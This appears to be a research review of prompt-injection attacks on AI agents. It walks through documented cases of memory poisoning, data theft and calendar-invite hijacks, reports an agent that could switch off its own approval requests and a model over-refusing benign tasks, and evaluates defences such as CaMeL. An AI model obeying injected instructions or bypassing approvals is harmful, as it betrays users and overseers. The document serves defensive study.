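Now suppose a defence halves the success rate at one stage. It does not matter which, because the product is 0.03 in every case. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts becomes

1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

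The defence halves the chance that each attempt succeeds, but the attacker still has a good chance overall. The attacker now needs 99 attempts instead of 49 for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the success rate were halved at all four stages, each attempt would succeed only 0.375% of the time, and 50 attempts would give a 17% chance of at least one success.

A single defence therefore breaks the chain only if it always works and the attack cannot avoid the stage where it applies. Patching a software flaw can come close to meeting these conditions, but training a model to resist injected instructions only makes each attempt less likely to succeed, and the attacker can keep trying.

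Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the result. For example, the attacker may not know which model the company uses. Suppose the email works 12% of the time on half of the possible models and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 6%, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls from 95% to about 50%.

Persistent attackers also adjust their methods after each success or failure, as Hutchins and colleagues observed. Someone who buys a copy of the same product can test hundreds of emails in private and send only the best one. The first email the company receives may then have a much higher chance of success than 6%.

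Defenders learn too. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting the company, which then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.1) ≈ 0.39

In this case, noticing one failure in ten protects the company better than halving the success rate at one stage. Doing both would reduce the attacker's chance to about 24%.

Hutchins and colleagues relied on attackers reusing tools and servers to save money, which would give defenders something to recognise. Text is much easier to change than malware. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, points out that many different wordings can lead a model to make the same tool call, so a filter that recognises known phrases will miss a reworded attempt. He recommends classifying attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve. A defender could also watch for the destination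 of the money or data, which is harder for the attacker to replace.

Each stage's probability must come from attempts in which the earlier stages succeeded. Multiplying a retrieval rate from one study by an obedience rate from another could give a badly wrong answer, because wording that helps an email match a search may also make a model more or less likely to obey it. McHugh suggests recording a range of success rates for each attack, since results vary with the model and the software around it.

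### Objections to the kill chain

One objection to kill chain models is that a single document can cover several stages. In a traditional break-in, the stages often leave separate traces, such as an email, a new program and a connection to an unfamiliar server. An injected email can contain everything from the jailbreak to the instructions for stealing data, and an agent may go through all the stages within seconds.

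McHugh therefore proposes describing an attack by its parts instead of its sequence. His model has seven components:

| Component | Its role |
|---|---|
| Carrier | The ordinary-looking content around the instruction |
| Delivery vector | The way the content reaches the model, directly or indirectly |
| Concealment | Anything that hides the instruction from people or filters |
| Context-break | Text that makes the trusted instructions seem to have ended |
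| Privilege escalation | A means of overcoming refusals, or of misusing permissions the agent already has |
| Payload | The attacker's objective |
| Return channel | The route by which results reach the attacker |

Listing the parts of an attack lets researchers change one part while keeping the rest the same. It also separates the route by which data leaves from command and control, the channel through which new orders arrive. EchoLeak had a route for data to leave but no command and control. However, a list of parts does not show a defender when to intervene.

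The stages can still be useful for that purpose, because the software around the model often handles them separately even when one email causes them all. For example, a program can check each mailbox search, saved note and payment individually. Jailbreaking and reconnaissance are harder to intercept, since both may happen while the model processes its context, before it calls any tool. A seven-stage kill chain may therefore offer fewer than seven places to stop an attack.

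The order also varies. Brodt and colleagues put persistence fourth, but a planted document or calendar invitation is in storage before the model reads it. In NVIDIA's own example, a forum post likewise enters the document store during the "poison" stage and hijacks the model later, so the text is already stored before the "persist" stage. McHugh lists which of his components usually appear at each promptware stage and finds no one-to-one match. He adds that the stages are optional and need not run in order.

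Attackers can skip optional stages, so blocking one of those stages won't stop every attack. For example, preventing all command and control would not have stopped EchoLeak. In the promptware model, only initial access and actions on objective are necessary for every harmful attack. Defences at the other stages can stop some attacks and limit the damage from others.

"Privilege escalation" normally means gaining permissions that a computer system would otherwise deny. In an article for Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues compare a jailbreak to moving from a standard user account to an administrator's. But in their paper, they acknowledge that models have no such accounts and redefine privilege as the model's willingness to do things that its training or instructions forbid.

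Let *P* be the set of actions that the agent's permissions allow and *W* the set that the model is willing to take. The agent can be made to perform only the actions in both sets:

*P* ∩ *W*

A jailbreak makes *W* larger, while traditional privilege escalation makes *P* larger. If an agent has no access to the payment system, no jailbreak will let it send money. The flaw in GitHub Copilot is closer to traditional privilege escalation, because the agent could turn off its own approval requests.

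McHugh separates *alignment bypass*, which overcomes a refusal, from *capability abuse*, which directs an agent to misuse permissions it already has. He classes EchoLeak mainly as capability abuse, because Copilot already had access to the data it exposed. Better training might prevent an alignment bypass, while a company can limit capability abuse by giving the agent fewer permissions. A defender who takes "privilege escalation" to mean "jailbreak" could overlook capability abuse.

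Brodt and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They offer the kill chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". They say it will not fit every attack, the boundaries between stages are not always sharp, and attackers may skip or merge stages or carry them out at the same time.

This is a good answer when a company uses the model to plan its defences. A team can ask what an attacker could do at each of the seven stages and find missing controls, even if real attacks happen in a different order. Brodt and colleagues argue that an application open to injection but with no persistence, no route to other systems and no powerful tools carries less risk than one that allows all seven stages, a comparison that does not depend on exact boundaries between stages.

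This answer is weaker when researchers use the model to measure attacks. Brodt and colleagues also count the stages in 36 studies and incidents and treat higher counts as a sign that attacks have become more advanced. These counts depend on how the stages are defined. For example, they record four stages for EchoLeak, including privilege escalation, but the count could drop to three if that stage required the attacker to overcome a refusal.

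## Documented cases, traced stage by stage

Brodt and colleagues applied their seven stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. These include EchoLeak, Morris II and the GitHub Copilot flaw, along with attacks on chatbots, AI browsers and a cryptocurrency wallet. Their analysis is the most detailed published record of how far such attacks have progressed, although researchers carried out nearly all of the attacks.

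### The 36 cases and a recount

Brodt and colleagues trace what they call "prominent studies and real-world incidents", drawn from academic papers, bug reports and a public contest. For each case, they note the target and how the attack carried out each stage it included. ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's AI agents, is typical and has four stages. The attacker's text arrives through a web form for sales enquiries (initial access) and overrides the agent's instructions (privilege escalation). It stays in stored records until a search retrieves it (persistence). The attack then sends customer data to an expired web domain that the system still trusts and that anyone could buy for $5 (actions on objective).

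Brodt and colleagues report at least 21 cases covering four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. Their table has 22 entries. The lower figure matches the number of cases from 2025 and January 2026, and the other seven date from 2024. In August, Schneier's website still listed the version of 10 February 2026 as the latest, so the discrepancy remains.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average | Four or more |
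|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 58% |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 | 71% |
| All | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 3.8 | 61% |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown steadily from two or three stages to as many as five, but most of that growth comes from comparing later years with just three cases from 2023. The average barely rose after 2024, and counting one fewer stage in three of the later cases would erase the increase in the last column. Morris II already had five stages in March 2024, and no case has had more.

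The starting point may also be too low. Brodt and colleagues count three stages and no lateral movement in Greshake and colleagues' 2023 study, although it included a mock-up of a self-spreading email. Counting that email as lateral movement would raise the total to four. Slides from Greshake's talk that year at Black Hat, a security conference, also list remote control, infected memory and spread to other models. But the agenda places worms and botnets under future attacks, so the talk is weak evidence that anyone had carried them out.

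All 22 of the longer attacks include persistence, lateral movement or both. Only two include command and control, and only one includes reconnaissance. An attacker can't poison the memory of a chatbot that has none, or move from an assistant to programs it isn't connected to. The longer attacks therefore partly reflect the features companies added to their products, as well as any improvement in the attackers' methods.

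The cases also reflect the interests of a few people. Brodt and colleagues credit 12 of the 36 cases to one researcher, Johann Rehberger. Three of the nine cases with five stages come from studies co-written by Ben Nassi, who is also one of the four people who developed the kill chain. Someone with no connection to the studies should repeat the coding, although these ties don't make it wrong.

Some of the codes are open to dispute. The doubt about whether EchoLeak involved privilege escalation also applies to two similar attacks on office assistants. Removing that stage from all three would reduce the number of cases with four or more stages from 22 to 19.

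The list of 36 is also incomplete. It omits a 2025 attack on OpenAI's coding agent that could give an outsider full remote control of the agent's working environment. *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the attack.

### From stolen conversations to remote control of ChatGPT

In May 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. A month later he sent OpenAI a complete attack that used planted memories to steal data. He called it SpAIware, and Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains how it worked.

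A user of ChatGPT's Mac app asks it to read an untrusted page or document. Instructions in the text lead ChatGPT to save a memory, which then loads in every new conversation. From then on, ChatGPT adds an invisible image to its answers and leaks the conversation through the image's address, as in EchoLeak, even if the user never opens the page or document again.

OpenAI had introduced a check on such addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The Mac app, released later, had the same weakness as the original web version. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, which stopped data from being sent out this way, but a web page could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

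Rehberger soon used that remaining weakness in a second attack, which he reported to OpenAI in early October. In Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, he describes storing a memory that sent ChatGPT to a page he controlled whenever the user began a conversation. ChatGPT then followed whatever instructions it found there. He called the hijacked copies of ChatGPT "ZombAIs".

Unlike SpAIware, ZombAI let Rehberger issue new orders after planting the memory. He first changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory, then had ChatGPT create an image based on the false memories. He also found a way to get data out through a site that OpenAI's address check trusted. The only other case among the 36 with command and control through the model itself is Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot whose influence lasted for a single session.

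Rehberger recommended that ChatGPT ask users before it saves a memory and stop calling tools automatically once a conversation contains untrusted text. He reported no fix for ZombAI. The security company Tenable found another way around the same address check and said in its advisory that OpenAI had not yet deployed a fix.

Tenable also found that ChatGPT passed web browsing to a separate model with no access to the user's memories. This separation should protect the memories from a malicious page, but it is incomplete because the main model still receives the browsing model's output.

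Memory remained a target in 2025. The security company Radware demonstrated ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that began with an email or file, stored itself in memory and spread to other users. Brodt and colleagues divide the attack into five stages. According to SecurityWeek, Radware reported the flaws in September and a fix followed on 16 December. Researchers had found other routes for stealing data after one was closed in 2024.

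### A calendar invitation that opened a window

The ChatGPT attacks needed the user to open a malicious page or document. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that an attacker could instead send the malicious text directly to a chosen person. It demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, delivered through emails, shared files and calendar invitations.

In the attack on home devices, the attacker planted instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, its calendar agent read the title and passed it to the orchestrator. Following the instructions, the orchestrator waited until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", then called the home agent, which opened a window. Other invitations made the home agent turn on a boiler or the lights.

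Google had designed the system so that only the orchestrator could start another agent and each agent's context stayed private. But the orchestrator had to read the calendar agent's output to answer the user, and that output included the attacker's text. The false error messages used by Triedman and colleagues exploited the same weakness.

Nassi and colleagues ran every attack on their own accounts, so no member of the public lost data or had a window opened remotely. The attacker needs to know the victim's email address, and the victim's settings must allow the invitation into the calendar. Someone the victim knows, such as a colleague or a former partner, may meet these conditions more easily than a stranger.

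They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. This figure comes from a scoring system that combines a threat's potential harm with its likelihood, and "likelihood" here means how easy an attack is to carry out. They score six factors from 0 to 3 and take the average. An attack like this one needs only a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common action by the user (2):

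(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

Any score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". A high score means many people could attempt the attack. It does not measure how many have tried or how often the attempts succeed.

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google had added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injected prompts. Google said extensive internal testing had validated these measures. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14 attacks.

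The three attacks compare as follows:

| Stage | SpAIware | ZombAI | Invitation, home devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A web page or document that ChatGPT reads | A web page that ChatGPT reads | The title of a calendar invitation |
| Privilege escalation | The text overrides ChatGPT's instructions | The text overrides ChatGPT's instructions | The text gives Gemini a new role and delays the action |
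| Reconnaissance | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |
| Persistence | A memory that loads in every conversation | A memory that loads in every conversation | An event that returns when the user asks about the calendar |
| Command and control | Skipped | ChatGPT keeps fetching new orders | Skipped |
| Lateral movement | Skipped | Skipped | From the calendar agent to the home agent |
| Actions on objective | Continuous theft of conversations | Data theft and other actions chosen later | Opening a window or switching on devices |
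| Company's response | Closed the route for data in the Mac app | No fix reported by Rehberger | Confirmations, address checks and classifiers |

Brodt and colleagues traced a different version of the invitation attack, in which Gemini opened the Zoom app and streamed video of the user. This version also covers five stages. Nassi and colleagues describe the step from one agent or app to another as gaining privileges, while Brodt and colleagues call it lateral movement, so a defender who compares the two accounts could easily count that step twice.

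### Money lost outside the laboratory

Judging by the works that Brodt and colleagues cite, 34 of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, security companies and other specialists, and another is a newspaper's test of ChatGPT's search tool. Many of these demonstrations worked on products that people were using at the time, but a successful attack on a researcher's own account is not evidence that criminals use it.

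In the remaining case, the Freysa contest of November 2024, participants tried to persuade an AI agent to release funds from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. The 482nd attempt succeeded, and the winner received about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues describe social engineering, such as posing as an administrator, and classify the attack as confusing the agent about its tools.

Freysa has been called the first real-world financial impact of promptware. The agent did hand over real money, which is more than most demonstrations achieve. However, it did so in a contest that invited people to try to win that money. The winner also wrote to the agent directly, so the case is weak evidence about whether a stranger could rob an unsuspecting user through a web page or email.

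A theft from the trading agent AIXBT in March 2025 may not have involved manipulation. Brodt and colleagues cite two news reports about it. According to the headline of the first, someone scammed the agent into sending 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency. According to the second, a hacker took about $100,000 worth of ether after gaining unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard. If the second report is correct, the attacker broke in and gave the agent orders as its operator would.

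The best evidence that criminals target agents is the collection of malicious skills that Guo and colleagues gathered. Criminals evidently thought the method was worth the effort, but the number of uploaded skills doesn't show how many agents installed the malware or how much money anyone lost.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were trying to plant favourable memories in people's AI assistants. Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one of them sold security products.

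The prompts were behind buttons and links that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. It contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The assistant therefore received the company's text as the user's own request. Free software lets website owners add such buttons, and its makers advertise it as a way to gain a presence in AI memory.

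This attack is simpler than most of the 36. The click provides initial access, and the saved note provides persistence. The attacker does not need to escalate privileges, because an assistant should remember a preference when its user asks. If the assistant later favours the company, the attack has achieved its objective.

Microsoft counted attempts but not how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a business ruined by biased investment advice, are hypothetical. Microsoft describes the practice as widespread and growing. The practice has probably spread among marketers, given the variety of companies involved, but one 60-day sample cannot measure growth. Microsoft also did not say how many links it checked or how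 many people clicked them.

Such figures can also change as people repeat them. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, refers to "over 50 companies", but Microsoft had found 50 prompts from 31 companies. The entry labels its summary as AI-generated.

Other disclosures since January 2026 come mainly from researchers. One is Cisco's MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code. At Black Hat in August, a researcher presented a chain of weaknesses in the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. Security Arsenal notes that OpenAI had not said attackers were exploiting them.

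Microsoft found that businesses have tried memory poisoning on the public for profit, so it is no longer only a technique that researchers warn about. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still described it that way. That description matches the public record for theft and sabotage, where SpAIware, ZombAI, MemoryTrap and Forcepoint's attack on a travel assistant were all researchers' work.

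### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Researchers usually publish an attack on a product after it works, and they rarely report how many other ideas failed. The 36 cases could be the successes from 40 attempts or from 40,000, so nobody can use the list to calculate an attack success rate or tell whether attacks are becoming more common.

Freysa is unusual because the failed attempts are on record. One of 482 attempts succeeded, or about 0.2%, but this rate is not the risk to a typical agent because the attempts came from people using different messages and the count stopped at the first success.

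The list can't be used to calculate a meaningful average loss either, because most of the 36 cases, unlike Freysa with its $47,000 loss, were demonstrations with no victim. Published cases also tend to be the more serious ones, since a flaw that exposes a company's email attracts more attention than one that spoils a summary.

Real attacks may also be missing, so the small number of known victims is poor evidence that there are few. A user may never notice a false memory that resembles an ordinary preference, and a company that does notice may not announce it. The victim's security software may also miss a theft, as it might have with ShadowLeak.

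Companies that run AI assistants could produce much better figures from their own records. For the links that Microsoft found, they could count how many people clicked, how many of those clicks saved a memory, and how many later answers changed because of those memories. If millions of people had clicked, even a low rate at the last step could affect many of them.

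## Defences at each stage, and how well they hold

Defences can act when content enters the agent, when the model interprets it, when the agent uses its memory, when it calls a tool, when an attack starts to spread, and afterwards, when someone has to repair the damage. Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 safeguards in their sources, which linked them to particular attacks in 660 pairs. Researchers had tested the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of these pairs. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32 of the tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

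A strong rating means that the safeguard dealt with the core of the attack and left it little chance of success under the test conditions. The ratings do not measure how well a typical product is protected. The average rating is probably lower because some tests come from papers that introduce an attack and try a few simple defences to show that it gets past them.

### Screening content before the model reads it

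A detector is a classifier that examines each page, email or tool result and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. The agent's software can then block the item or remove the suspicious passage. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter, which compares the untrusted text with the user's request, deletes instructions that look hostile and keeps the information the task needs.

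Some of these safeguards help much more than others. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

Detectors can also stop the agent from doing its job. *AgentDojo*, a widely used benchmark, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings, and 35 possible goals for an attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o under attack completed 61% of the ordinary tasks without a detector, but only 32% with one.

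Two simpler measures raised the completion rate. *Prompt sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, raised it to 70%. *Spotlighting*, which marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin clearer to the model, raised it to 66%. These figures measure completed tasks rather than blocked attacks. Some tasks were impossible for any agent because the injection had replaced information they required, such as the details of a bill.

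Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in a million. A detector that caught all eight and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms. The rate is different for targeted email attacks, but by the time one arrives, the user may have learned to dismiss the warnings.

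### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give instructions different authority depending on their source. In a typical training example, a tool's output contains a command that conflicts with the user's request, and the training rewards the model for ignoring the command. This needs no change to the agent's software and no extra decisions from the user.

However, a model can become too cautious. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks when no injection was present. They suspect the model associated the benchmark with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in normal use.

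A model trained on known attacks may also do well on a fixed test but fail against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

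Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers considerable resources, so the 90% success rate is not the risk an ordinary user faces. But the result means that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will last. Baek and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed tested defences against adaptive attackers, and that the studies measured success in too many different ways to compare easily.

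### How well current models resist

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test included. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In coding and computer-use tests without extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. A model can therefore become more resistant to prompt injection without getting better at refusing malicious requests from its user.

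The July system card for Opus 5 describes the tests in detail. One is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. It contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on many models. The attacks are fixed, so they do not adapt to the model under test. Anthropic reported the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

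| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

The Claude models had no extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some. Anthropic ran this comparison of its own models with its competitors', so the same comparison would be more credible if one of the two government institutes ran it.

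A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 38%. It is probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refined their methods. These results are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason before acting. The brackets give the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack.

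| Setting | Attempts per scenario | How the attacker adapted | Success without extra safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Trained against earlier models on the same scenarios | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | Trained directly on the test scenarios | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | Attacks by professional testers, in an evaluation that Anthropic calls adaptive | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

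Each row is a separate test, so the rates do not show which setting is safest. In the coding test, only about one attempt in 180 succeeded, but the attacks still broke a third of the scenarios. VentureBeat reports a steeper rise over repeated attempts for an older model, Opus 4.6, when it operated a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

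The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were *probes*, Anthropic's detectors for tool results. The browser test used *auto mode*, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights the zero in the last row, but without auto mode, attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic says these attackers refined their attacks by interacting with the model but doesn't say they adapted to auto mode, so an attacker who studied both layers might do better. The results also omit how many legitimate actions the safeguards blocked.

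OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered less. According to VentureBeat, it tested known attacks on connectors, which link an assistant to outside services.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who do not work for a model developer, built *MultiAgentDojo*, a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. Without defences outside the model, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

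The fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had a rate of only 2.1%, but it completed just 28% of the ordinary tasks, so lack of skill may have protected it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, because the attacks did not adapt. They cite a large competition in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model tested.

### Protecting memory

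Researchers have tested two simple defences against AgentPoison, which uses a trigger phrase to retrieve planted records. A *perplexity filter* rejects text that a language model finds improbable, and *query rephrasing* rewords the user's request to try to remove the trigger. Truong-Le and colleagues judged that both give limited protection.

Another option is to record the *provenance* of each memory, meaning where it came from. The software stores the source and date with the entry, and a note based on several items inherits the label of the least trusted one:

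trust(note) = min(trust(*s*₁), …, trust(*s*ₙ))

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the sources. The purchasing agent could still use a low-trust note to find a supplier's catalogue, but its software would refuse to take a bank account number from one. The software has to enforce this rule itself, because models pay little attention to labels in their context, as Lee and Tiwari found.

Provenance labels can become useless if everything ends up labelled low-trust. If 30% of an agent's notes come from outsiders and a summary draws on ten notes at random, the chance that the summary inherits a low-trust label is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Keeping memories short and separate would slow the spread of low-trust labels, and a person could check an important fact and raise its trust rating.

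Memories can also expire. In the earlier example, the search retrieved a forged letter about the supplier Northgate in 6 of the agent's 200 tasks in a year. If the letter expired after 30 days, it would affect about half a task on average:

6 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.5

A false line in a file that loads in every task would still affect about 16 tasks before it expired. Expiry therefore protects best against entries that load only when a rare search retrieves them. Expiry would also delete useful facts, such as the dinner assistant's note that its user is vegetarian, unless the user renewed them. An attacker who can plant an entry once may be able to plant it again after it expires.

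These calculations show what the designs could achieve under simple assumptions. They do not replace tests on agents with months of real memories.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything untrusted

Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. A *privileged* model plans the task and never sees untrusted text, while a *quarantined* model reads that text and has no tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues built on this principle in 2025. CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan as a short program. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

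Suppose the user tells the dinner assistant, "Email Priya the address of the restaurant she suggested." The privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a program with six steps:

1. Find Priya's email address in the user's contacts.
2. Fetch her latest message.
3. Ask the quarantined model for the name of the restaurant in it.
4. Find the restaurant's web page.
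5. Ask the quarantined model for the street address on the page.
6. Send the street address to Priya.

The restaurant's page contains an instruction to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. The quarantined model reads it in step 5 and may be fooled, but it cannot open the mailbox or send anything. The program has no step that fetches invoices, and nothing on the page can add one. At worst, the attacker in this task can make the quarantined model return something false, such as the wrong address or a harmful link, which the assistant then sends to Priya.

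A fixed plan does not prevent every theft. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send an invoice to the address in the accountant's latest email. An attacker who forges that email can supply their own address, and the plan will run exactly as written. CaMeL deals with this by recording who may read each value. A value *v* that the program computes from *v*₁ to *v*ₙ may go only to people who are allowed to read all of them:

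readers(*v*) = readers(*v*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*v*ₙ)

Before sending text *m* to recipient *r*, the interpreter checks that

*r* ∈ readers(*m*)

Only the user and the real accountant are allowed to read the invoice, so the interpreter blocks the email to the attacker. The same rule can block useful work. If the user wants to tell Priya which evenings are free, the assistant has to ask for permission, because the answer comes from a private calendar that she isn't allowed to read.

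An assistant built on CaMeL also cannot plan for "do whatever Priya asks in her email" without reading the email. False evidence, such as a fake laboratory ranking, can still pass through the quarantined model and determine which chair the purchasing agent buys. CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description could reach the privileged model directly. Someone would have to check the tools before the agent loads them.

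### What CaMeL achieves and costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found similar security with several agents. When each agent used CaMeL separately, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. They turned off the rules about who may read what, so the fixed plans alone produced this result.

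CaMeL reduced task completion more than the earlier report suggests. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks that several agents complete together, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used 112 tasks, and another language model judged the results.

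Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so someone must describe each tool's exact output format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions before measuring the losses, so an agent without them would probably do worse. Stronger models generally coped better with the restrictions, so the losses may shrink as models improve.

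None of MultiAgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the results could not show the protection CaMeL adds. The case for using CaMeL with such a model depends on attacks outside the benchmark. That case is still strong, because software enforces the limits on the plan whether or not the model recognises an attack.

### Permissions, isolation and approval

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions that its task needs. For the restaurant request, the assistant's software could allow it to read Priya's messages, search the web and send one email to her, then withdraw all three permissions. If an injection got through, the assistant still couldn't access the invoices.

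Someone has to choose those permissions, though, and it is hard to predict which ones an open-ended task will need. If they are too narrow, the assistant keeps stopping to ask for more. A fixed set for each product is easier to manage but has to cover every task a user might request.

*Isolation*, or sandboxing, limits what a program can reach. A coding agent might work on a copy of a project, with access to only a few approved websites and no passwords. These limits also block legitimate work, such as downloading a new software library, and every exception gives an attacker another possible way in.

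Truong-Le and colleagues point out that containment measures like these limit what happens if the model follows malicious text, but do not stop that text from reaching the model.

Many products also request a person's approval for sensitive actions. The software can guard against misleading summaries by showing the actual recipient, amount and attachments, and against approval fatigue by requesting approval less often. If the purchasing agent requests approval only when the supplier is new or the account number has changed, the manager might see ten requests a year instead of 200. The reduction depends on choosing the right conditions, and an attacker will look for a harmful order that meets none of them.

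### Stopping attacks between agents

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed with three agents that all used CaMeL. An orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague named Julie.

An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents followed their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a request from its user and added an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. It resembles the false reports in Triedman and colleagues' attacks on orchestrators.

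They also prove that the problem is general for systems in which agents call other agents as tools, assuming one agent's request to another can depend on a tool's output. If any tool can return untrusted data, then for at least one possible user request, that data will shape another agent's plan.

*Multi-CaMeL* divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter blocks a call if the instruction depends on any tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instruction, for example "send the supplied summary to Julie". Its program can pass the summary on without the model reading it.

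With multi-CaMeL, none of the 949 attack cases succeeded against any of the five models. With that many cases, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as 0.4% for each model. On AssetOpsBench, the extra restriction lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. The design covers agents in a hierarchy controlled by one developer, so it would not stop Morris II, which spreads by ordinary email between different people's assistants.

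For a worm like that, a defender can reduce *R*, the average number of new infections from each compromised agent. Requiring approval before an assistant emails many people reduces the number of contacts, and removing copied instructions from drafts lowers the chance that each contact leads to an infection. Imperfect measures can still stop an outbreak if they keep *R* below 1.

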